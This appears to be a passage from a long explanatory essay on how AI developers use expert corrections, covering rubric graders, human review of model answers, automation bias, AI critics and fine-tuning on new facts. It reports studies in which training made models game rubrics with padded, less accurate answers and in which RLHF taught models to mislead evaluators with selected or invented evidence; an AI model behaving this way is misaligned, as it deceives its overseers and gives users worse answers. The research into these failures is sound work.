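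- **Partly met (36%).** The criterion requires the answer to mention black stools and vomiting blood, but the answer mentions only black stools.
- **Implied but not stated (35%).** The criterion requires an explanation of the bleeding risk, but the answer only advises against ibuprofen.
- **Too vague (29%).** The criterion requires a suggestion of paracetamol, but the answer suggests "a milder painkiller".

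The weak grader awarded about seven times as many undeserved points as the strong one, but the two made almost the same mix of mistakes. Using a second automated grader to check the first may therefore help less than expected, because both may give undeserved points to the same answers. The three checking models could share some of these weaknesses too, in which case the true rates are higher.

### Faults that no criterion covers

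A grader that applies a rubric perfectly will still miss errors the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose an answer advises a patient on warfarin against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk, suggests paracetamol and lists the signs of bleeding. It earns all 23 points in the pharmacist's rubric. But it also calls naproxen a safe alternative, although naproxen raises the risk of bleeding too. The answer keeps its full score because the pharmacist did not think to include a criterion about naproxen.

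Mahmoud and colleagues found signs that this happens on a large scale. They compared the model before and after it was trained on medical questions with the stronger grader. The three checking models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

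The rubrics' weights probably explain much of this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% went to avoiding faults or being correct. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and lowered it slightly for the second. The model's answers also became much longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy even safety criteria by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor, without assessing the risk.

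A model generated the rubrics for this experiment, and experts might have included more criteria about mistakes. But even in HealthBench, where doctors wrote the rubrics, 76% of the weight is on criteria that reward an answer for including something. This is partly because such criteria are easier to grade. A grader can easily check whether an answer mentions paracetamol, but checking that it contains no false statements requires knowing which statements are false.

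The comparison without rubrics also used models as judges, so it would be useful to know whether doctors would prefer the shorter answers as well. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would solve the problem.

### Attempts to prevent exploitation

A better grader is the best-supported remedy so far. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, medical answers lost 2.26 points of overall quality after training with the weak grader and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The strong grader may well be worth the extra computing cost, but answers still lost quality with it, so accurate grading alone isn't enough.

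Another remedy is to stop training in time. A weak grader's score can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues instead have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should be close if the model has learned what the rubric requires. The gap between them stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of when the checking models' scores peaked. The method needs no outside grader, but it cannot detect a fault that the rubric leaves out.

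*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. To detect exploitation, it grades the model's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another developer, and treats a growing gap between the two scores as a warning sign. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the faulty rubric unchanged, and aims to repair it before training begins.

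The developer could find missing criteria, such as the one about naproxen, by having a pharmacist read some of the highest-scoring answers during training without looking at the rubric first. Hiding criteria at random will not find them. Reading fifty answers at four an hour would take 12.5 hours and cost about $1,400 at $111 an hour. The pharmacist can then add a deduction to the rubric for each new mistake she finds, and the grader can apply it to thousands of later answers.

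## Testing whether expert review still improves the answers

An expert who reviews an answer may fix a mistake, miss it, or make a good answer worse. As a model improves, more of its answers are already good before an expert reviews them, so review that improved an older model's answers can make a newer model's answers worse. Developers therefore need to keep testing whether review improves the answers, as well as testing the model itself.

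### When review starts to do harm

Suppose 20% of 1,000 answers contain a serious error. An expert finds and corrects 60% of the faulty answers (her catch rate) but introduces a serious error into 3% of the sound ones, perhaps because she relies on an outdated guideline. She corrects 120 of the 200 faulty answers and introduces errors into 24 of the 800 sound ones, so the number of faulty answers falls from 200 to 104.

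Now suppose a better model makes serious errors in only 2% of its answers, or 20 out of 1,000. The same expert corrects 12 of the 20 faulty answers but introduces errors into about 29 of the 980 sound ones. Her review increases the number of faulty answers from 20 to about 37, even though she corrects and introduces errors at the same rates as before.

Review breaks even when the two effects are equal. If *e* is the error rate, the expert mends a share *e* × 0.6 of all answers and spoils a share (1 − *e*) × 0.03. Setting these equal gives:

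break-even error rate = spoil rate ÷ (catch rate + spoil rate) = 0.03 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 4.8%

The 60% and 3% are assumptions, and the result changes a good deal with other values:

| Catch rate | Sound answers spoiled | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 33% | 3% | 8.3% |

For a good model, stopping experts from spoiling correct answers helps more than getting them to catch more errors. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 90% lowers the break-even rate by a third, while cutting the spoil rate from 3% to 1% lowers it by two-thirds.

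The error rate in the formula is the rate among the answers the expert sees, which may be much higher than the model's overall rate. If a filter selects answers of which 10% are faulty, the expert corrects 60 of every 1,000 and introduces errors into 27, so the review is worthwhile even for a model that is usually right.

Some errors also matter more than others. If the errors the expert fixes are on average ten times as serious as the ones she introduces, we can multiply the catch rate by ten, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.5%. A developer could therefore reasonably keep reviewing answers about warfarin long after it stops reviewing recipes. The formula also leaves out the expert's time, and doctors may spend longer editing an AI reply than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

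### Planting known errors

An expert can miss an error because she didn't read carefully enough or because she lacks the knowledge to recognise it. A tired pharmacist may skim past the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, even though she knows it is false. A family doctor may read a false claim about a rare blood disease several times and still believe it. Shorter sessions might help the pharmacist, but the family doctor needs a better source or a more specialised colleague.

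A developer can test expert reviewers by planting errors in some of the answers they review under normal working conditions. The catch rate is the share of planted errors the experts fix, and the spoil rate is the share of good answers they make worse. Other specialists need to verify the good answers first, because even test sets written by experts contain many errors.

Afterwards, the developer can show the expert each passage where she missed an error and ask whether it is correct. If the pharmacist now corrects it at once, she missed the error because she was not paying attention. If she looks it up and still approves it, she was not able to recognize the error.

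Planted errors may not resemble the model's real ones, so the developer should also test the review on ordinary answers. The developer can show the original and edited versions, in random order, to specialists who did none of the editing, and ask which is better. The specialists must not know which version was edited, and they need enough time to look things up. The editors would be poor judges because they presumably thought each change was an improvement.

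A small test gives only rough estimates. If experts fix 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If they spoil 9 of 300 correct answers, the true spoil rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.6%. Taken together, these ranges put the break-even error rate between 2% and 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the spoil rate, so a developer should include many more correct answers than planted errors.

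This also makes the test more realistic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for reporting an abnormality when a larger share of the scans they read show cancer. Experts who encounter a planted error in every fifth answer may likewise become more suspicious than in ordinary work. They would then catch more errors in the test than usual, and perhaps spoil more answers too.

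### Errors that experts could have caught

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

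In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed drafted replies that contained four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies unedited. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts. At that rate of catching errors, if the doctors also made 3% of the correct drafts wrong, their review would improve the replies overall only if more than 8.3% of the drafts were faulty.

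Most of these failures were probably lapses in attention. Some of the doctors may not have known the latest vaccination advice, but primary care doctors learn to recognise ketoacidosis, and only five of the 20 flagged it. The reply about the child was faulty mainly because of what it left out, and omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech.

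Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 correct drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, reviewers may catch an even smaller share of a very good model's errors, which would raise the break-even rate as the model's error rate falls.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it as closely as one could. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

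| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions alone, because the left-hand column shows how the radiologists did with correct suggestions. Without any suggestion, they might have done worse than 80%. Sánchez also points out that the supposed AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

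*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided readings for comparison. Nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without marks from an AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear 63.3% of the time without the marks and 23.3% with them. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that long experience protects people completely, but both studies suggest that it helps.

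The lack of a warning can mislead people too. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. A pharmacist who anchors on a draft that leaves out the signs of bleeding could similarly overlook the omission.

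Training does not seem to solve the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so we don't know whether they would have done even worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert, so the problem is not specific to machines.

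An expert may resist bad advice better if she commits to her own view first. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 university-educated people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw an AI judge's scores, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced 26 of the AI's scores with wrong ones, each at least two points off on a five-point scale.

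The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the AI's accurate ones. They caught 55% of the scores that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. But they rarely adopted the wrong scores. They revised only 21% of their 312 ratings on the affected items, and 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings, moved towards the planted score.

Dong and colleagues stress that experts often noticed a bad score from the AI without revising their own. This seems less worrying because an expert whose first score was right has no reason to change it. The experiment did not include raters who saw the AI's scores from the start, so it can't prove that scoring first protected the experts. But scoring first is an easy precaution, and the experiments with radiologists show how badly reviewers can do without it.

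### Comparing edited with unedited answers

Human review clearly helps when drafts are bad enough. *For the record* reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The initial rate is so far above break-even that even a careless reviewer would do more good than harm.

Results are mixed when the drafts are better. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invented statement in an audit of 50 AI-written drafts. The invented statement described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six doctors removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error is weak evidence of how often they catch mistakes, but these doctors evidently read the drafts. The omissions were probably minor, since doctors who wrote the same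 notes by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited AI-written and doctor-written summaries of patients' hospital stays. Senior doctors then rated the edited versions about equal overall, but found slightly more invented details, most of them minor, in those that came from the AI. The junior doctors had made over 20% fewer edits to the AI's summaries, which needed less work in most respects, so they may have checked those summaries less closely. Some of the AI's invented details remained after editing, but the comparison does not show whether the editing improved the AI's drafts.

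Editing can also fail to improve a text when the editors have an incentive to improve it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 869 sessions in which people edited abstracts of computer science papers. The data come from the experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, which rewarded editors if reviewers accepted their work. The source texts were 45 published abstracts and an AI-written version of each. The researchers scored the texts with 25 computer measures of style in five groups.

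Before editing, the AI's abstracts had better sentence structure and made it clearer who did what, but they were less coherent as a whole. These differences remained after editing, even though an average session involved 300 edits. Only two of the five group scores for the AI's abstracts changed significantly. The editors made the text more concise but less clear about who did what. Their edits tended to improve the weakest passages and worsen the strongest.

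This last finding is partly what we should expect from the method. A very high score is partly luck, so almost any rewording of the passage will probably lower it. A very low score will tend to rise for the same reason. Da Silva and colleagues also measured only style, so an editor could correct a false claim about the paper's results without improving any of the 25 measures.

Human reviewers gave a more favourable verdict on the same experiment. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, they voted on the edited abstracts without knowing who or what had written the drafts. Careful stylistic edits raised the chance of acceptance, especially for AI-written abstracts that the editors knew to be AI-written. But these votes didn't directly compare the edited abstracts with the drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked judges to compare paragraphs before and after creative writers edited them, and the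 judges usually preferred the edited versions. The original paragraphs came from 2024 models, so the result may not hold for current ones.

A developer can also use blind comparison to filter the expert's edits. At an error rate of 2%, the expert in our example made 12 answers significantly better and 29 significantly worse. Suppose a second specialist compares the two versions of each answer and picks the correct one 80% of the time. She keeps about 10 of the 12 good edits and about 6 of the 29 bad ones, so the number of faulty answers falls from 20 to about 16 instead of rising to 37. She reads only these 41 pairs and any with harmless changes, which takes much less work than reviewing all 1,000 answers again.

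### Experts with AI against AI alone

The unedited answer shows how well the AI does alone, and experts who use AI do not always do as well. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

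The doctors were given a chatbot to question as they liked, not finished answers to edit, so the trial does not show that they made GPT-4's answers worse. They may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. It also used only six cases.

In a later trial of patient care decisions, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, but about as well as GPT-4 alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work in which doctors gained more from AI after training in its use, or when it was built into their workflow. A doctor who improves with AI may still do worse than the AI alone, so these results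 don't settle whether a developer should let doctors edit a model's answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on combining people with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments used fairly simple systems that predate today's language models, and that the results varied greatly.

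An expert has to recognize when a model is wrong to improve on one that is usually right. Jain and colleagues got a small gain by sending people only the sentences in which the model had low confidence, while Shi and colleagues found no average gain from similar rules on a wider range of tasks. Experts are most likely to add value on topics where they still clearly outperform the model, so developers should compare results separately for each topic. If pharmacists improved answers about drug interactions but worsened those about colds, an average over all of medicine could hide both effects.

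### Errors that experts do not recognise

A teaching video in the study by Dong and colleagues wrongly stated that cells copy their DNA in the first phase of meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The copying happens before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. The raters were experts in teaching, and a biologist would probably have noticed the mistake. But specialists lack expertise in most fields, and an answer about a pregnant woman with epilepsy and a kidney problem may require knowledge of three.

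Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems, usually within three to ten minutes. After training on human feedback, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. Evaluators' chance of approving a wrong answer rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

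The models had learned to get past the evaluators without anybody intending it. They supported wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' simple tests. These models are now old, and experts with more time would have caught more of the errors. But the same thing could happen in any correction loop. Training removes the errors that experts notice and leaves or even rewards the ones they miss, so experts may catch a smaller share of the errors in each new version. A developer should therefore keep updating its planted errors, ideally with real ones that took a long investigation to find.

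### Tools for reviewers

An AI critic can help with both problems, because it doesn't get tired and may catch errors that the expert lacks the knowledge to spot. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each bug, which gave the researchers known errors for training and testing.

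CriticGPT caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. Evaluators preferred its critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so human review still helped by filtering out false alarms.

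A critic's false alarms matter because they can lead an expert to change a correct answer. Suppose a critic raises an expert's catch rate from 60% to 80%, but also raises her spoil rate from 3% to 5%. The break-even error rate, at which she fixes as many answers as she spoils, rises from 4.8% to 5.9%. If the model has a 20% error rate, she now fixes 160 answers per 1,000 and spoils 40, a net gain of 120, compared with 96 without the critic. If the error rate is 2%, she fixes 16 and spoils 49, a net loss of 33, compared with about 17 without the critic. A developer that measures only how many errors its critic finds would miss this added harm.

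Jain and colleagues also tested different kinds of AI assistance for the raters who checked Gemini's sentences. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at telling when to trust it when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, probably because they could check a quotation themselves instead of just accepting a verdict.

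Explanations have a mixed record elsewhere. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased answer, doctors' own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The doctors also tended to rate these answers as neutral or poor, so many of them seem to have sensed a problem they couldn't solve. The study's estimates are extremely imprecise, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites other evidence that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. According to the same review, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

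The strongest results for AI assistance come from tasks where checking is easy. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez summarises, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while the standard two readers found 5.0. AI support also cut the amount of reading by 44%. Sánchez suggests that this works because the AI marks a particular spot that the radiologist can inspect, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a critic should point to a particular sentence and a source instead of declaring the answer unsafe.

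Average results can hide errors on hard cases. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions an assistant for pathologists that improved their performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Developers most need experts for hard cases, so they should report any tool's effect on those cases separately.

Another approach is to have the model interview patients and leave the medical advice to a doctor. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, that was not allowed to give patients individual medical advice. AMIE interviewed actors playing patients, then wrote a summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A primary care doctor edited these and decided what to tell the patient. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and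 other doctors did the same job as AMIE under the same restrictions.

The supervising doctors made better decisions when AMIE had done the interview. But this could be because AMIE wrote better drafts, so we can't infer how many errors the supervisors caught. The researchers also admit that they probably underestimated the human interviewers, who do not normally work under such restrictions. The design is still useful for review in practice, because the doctor receives the evidence from the interview along with the conclusions.

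Experts who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. A Polish study covered 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After AI became routine, the share of their examinations without AI that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Margondai and colleagues note that the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures did not decline significantly. The evidence is thin, but the risk is easy to monitor. A developer can reserve some planted errors for sessions without the critic and check whether experts catch a smaller share of them over time.

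### Machine-checked proofs

In some fields, a program can check an answer more reliably than any expert. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. If a specialist needed a week to check each one, checking them all would take about 15 years of full-time work, and few people are qualified to check some of the results.

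Many of the manuscripts include proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out each step formally, and a small program verifies that it follows from earlier steps, definitions and accepted axioms. Fatigue and persuasive writing can affect a human reviewer but not this check. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

The expert still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If the claim covers all whole numbers but the formal statement covers only even ones, Lean will accept a correct proof of the weaker result. Reading one statement and its definitions should usually take much less time than checking a long proof, so the expert can concentrate on a part of the work she can judge.

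This makes formal proof the most effective of these tools where it is available, but it covers only claims that people can state in a formal language. For example, it could verify that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a given formula, but not that the formula is right for a frail patient on warfarin, which depends on evidence about patients and on somebody's judgement of that evidence.

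## Handling topics that few or no experts cover

A developer can hire a pharmacist to judge evidence about warfarin, but it has never hired experts on many other topics, and for some there may be no expert to hire.

### How large the gap is

Outsiders can't count the topics that developers' private corrections cover, but public tests give a rough idea of where developers have looked for faults. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 tests of AI models with O*NET, a US government list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each test question to similar tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 924 tasks (4.9%) were covered, and only 208 occupations had any covered tasks.

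| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. But a developer may have thousands of private corrections in a field without a public test. Mercor also left out tests that only require answers or advice, so a set of medical questions like HealthBench would not qualify. This is probably part of the reason the figure for healthcare is low. Mercor calls its results provisional and warns that an incomplete list of tests makes coverage look too low. It also sells expert data, so it benefits if developers believe the gap is large.

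Developers seem to start with the work on which employers spend most. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* summarises another study that matched tests to occupations and found that the tests mostly measure software engineering. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Mercor found that tests cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

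The gap between languages is easier to measure because some multilingual training data is public. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected edits in 13 languages besides English, none of them native to Africa or South Asia. Of the 4,869 edited answers in these languages, about 1,600 were in Chinese and about 90 in Indonesian. All the science and programming tasks were in English.

*Aya Dataset* (2024) describes a much broader project, in which volunteers wrote or edited 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. About a third of the pairs were edits. The project left out any language with fewer than 50 contributions. Among the rest, Malagasy had 14,597 and Kurdish had 79. In 12 languages, five or fewer people did all the work, and Zulu and Sindhi had one volunteer each. If a lone volunteer misunderstood the instructions or wrote oddly, nobody else's work could balance it out.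 The volunteers were fluent speakers rather than subject-matter experts, so a medical answer in Zulu may not have come from a doctor.

Newer projects have added more data, often with help from models. *Pragyaan* (2025) offers 22,500 instructions with answers and 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages. People produced these by refining text that models had drafted, which works only if the drafts are good enough to refine. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers wrote a test of everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. A few groups had a model draft their questions, and the two groups that reported how many they kept had discarded 78% and 85% of the drafts.

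The best proprietary model had a 68% gap in accuracy between its best and worst languages on a set of questions that the researchers translated into 131 of these varieties. If that means percentage points, its accuracy in the worst language was at most 32%, compared with 25% from guessing among the four options. Developers can use *Global PIQA* to find such weaknesses, but its licence terms forbid training on it, so they can't use it to fix them.

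### What it would cost to close the gap

Suppose a developer wanted 50 usable corrections for each of the 18,797 tasks, or about 940,000 in total. At $276 each, as in the pharmacist example, they would cost about $260 million, which is less than 1% of what OpenAI planned to spend on training models in 2026. At 2.5 hours of expert time per usable correction, 4,700 people working ten hours a week could produce them in 50 weeks. Mercor alone has about 30,000 people active each week.

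So a large developer could afford this, but the corrections would cover each topic thinly. One of O*NET's tasks for lawyers is to interpret laws, rulings and regulations for individuals and businesses, which is a good part of legal work. Of fifty corrections for that task, one or two would be about tenancy law. O*NET also describes American jobs. Repeating the exercise in Aya's 65 languages would cost about $17 billion, and experts would have to rewrite the legal answers for each country.

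Many corrections also go out of date. A corrected tax threshold, for example, may last only a year. If a fifth of the corrections needed replacing each year, upkeep would cost about $52 million a year. The fifth is only an assumption, and the true share must vary a great deal between fields, since a corrected proof stays correct. The developer would also have to find the outdated corrections, which is much easier if each one includes its date and the guideline or law it is based on.

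Developers can probably fill the gap for court clerks by paying them, since there are plenty of clerks and few developers seem to have asked. Money helps less when the right people are hard to reach. *SurveyLens* (2026) recruited 30 people with or near a doctorate to judge literature surveys in ten disciplines, but found only one biologist, one physicist and one psychologist. None of these professions is rare, and some of the 30 worked unpaid as a favour, so a developer that paid well would do better. But a second specialist in one rare disease will be much harder to find than a second physicist.

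### Four kinds of unfamiliar topic

A topic may lack experts because few people study it, it is too new, it crosses several disciplines, or nobody has established expertise in it. A reviewer's alternatives to an expert depend on which of these reasons applies.

Suppose a parent asks about a metabolic disease that affects a few hundred children worldwide. A paediatrician who has never seen a case can check the answer against published case reports and advice from the clinics that treat it. The few doctors who know the disease well should spend their time on work that only they can do, such as writing a rubric or settling disputes. If only one of them is available, the developer can check her consistency over time but not her agreement with other experts.

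Some topics have few experts because they are new. Nobody has years of experience with a drug that regulators approved last week, so the reviewer has to rely on official documents, such as the approved label and the trial reports. A pharmacist who has never dispensed the drug can still read these far better than a generalist. Her correction may need changing within months, as doctors report side effects that the trials missed.

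Some questions cross disciplines. An engineer with epilepsy might ask whether he can take a job on an offshore wind farm. A neurologist could check the advice about his medication, and an employment lawyer could check the advice about discrimination. Each might approve their own part without noticing that a drug that causes dizziness is dangerous for someone who climbs ladders. One person should therefore read the whole answer and ask each specialist how their part affects the others.

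When no suitable specialist is available, reviewers tend to judge sources and organisation instead. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), three AI researchers judged machine-written literature surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. They assessed the use of literature, organisation, writing and completeness, but the project did not ask them to verify every technical claim. That was reasonable, but a high score on a topic without specialist reviewers is weak evidence that the claims are true.

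No profession can settle some questions, such as whether a chatbot should encourage a lonely teenager to treat it as a friend, but reviewers can still judge the reasoning in an answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes choosing reviewers who can separate evidence from interpretation and notice hidden assumptions, preferably people whose conclusions others routinely challenge at work. Candidates judge practice cases, some of them ambiguous, and the organisers assess how carefully they reason rather than whether they reach the expected answer. Each panel includes people from different professions and schools of thought so that the criteria do not merely reflect one group's preferences.

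This seems sensible, but such a panel can only write criteria that its members share. They may all agree that an answer should be honest about weak evidence and still disagree about the teenager. The developer then has to choose a policy, and should state that the policy is its own choice and not an expert finding.

### Can an AI assistant replace the missing expert?

A developer might also have a capable non-specialist review the answers with help from an AI assistant, but the evidence for this is discouraging so far. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with AI help. More structured kinds of help gave no overall advantage over letting people consult a strong model. The researchers tested only simple procedures and questions with two possible answers, so better designs may exist. But a non-specialist who consults a model and accepts its verdict adds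 little to what the model could have done alone.

It would help to have better tests of whether non-experts or weaker models can judge the work of stronger models. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers collections of answers with marked errors, partly for this purpose. Models sometimes did better than human experts on these collections, particularly on one set of medical questions, so a specialist isn't always a reliable standard.

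### Does a correction on one topic help on others?

If experts can't cover every topic, their corrections matter much more if they carry over to the topics left out. Corrections to how a model answers seem to carry over better than corrections to facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites a 2023 study in which models mostly learned the style of their SFT data rather than its facts. InstructGPT also fits this pattern, since it could follow instructions in French after training almost entirely in English.

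A pharmacist's edits might teach a model to ask what other medicines someone takes before it recommends a painkiller. That habit is just as useful for drugs that no expert has covered, but a specific correction, such as one about ibuprofen and warfarin, will help with few of them.

Teaching the model new facts can even damage what it already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They put each question to a Google model, PaLM 2-S, in ten different ways, and collected its most likely answer and 16 random samples each time. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

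- **Highly known:** the most likely answer was correct all ten times.
- **Maybe known:** the most likely answer was correct only some of the time.
- **Weakly known:** only some of the random samples were correct.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was correct.

The researchers trained the model on facts from one group at a time and tested it on facts not in the training data. The table shows its accuracy at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data, when it had learned every training example.

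| Training facts | All test facts: best point | All test facts: full training | Highly known test facts: best point | Highly known test facts: full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After full training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known facts wrong. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the damage came late. When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted its accuracy fairly well:

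accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the training data that is known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. If half of the data is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, falling to about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. On question types absent from training, the two effects were smaller, at 3.2 and 3.0, but in the same direction, so new facts of one type made the model worse at other types.

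This is a problem for expert correction, because the facts a model lacks are the ones a developer most wants an expert to supply. The results also suggest that a developer could test the model before paying for a set of factual corrections, by asking it each question several times. Training on facts that the model sometimes got right gave the best results, probably because it brought out knowledge the model already had. If the model never gets a fact right, SFT may not be the best way to supply it.

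Gekhman and colleagues also found two simple remedies, stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. They used a single model and one-line answers, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in longer answers and in ordinary instruction data.

### Learning new facts with less damage

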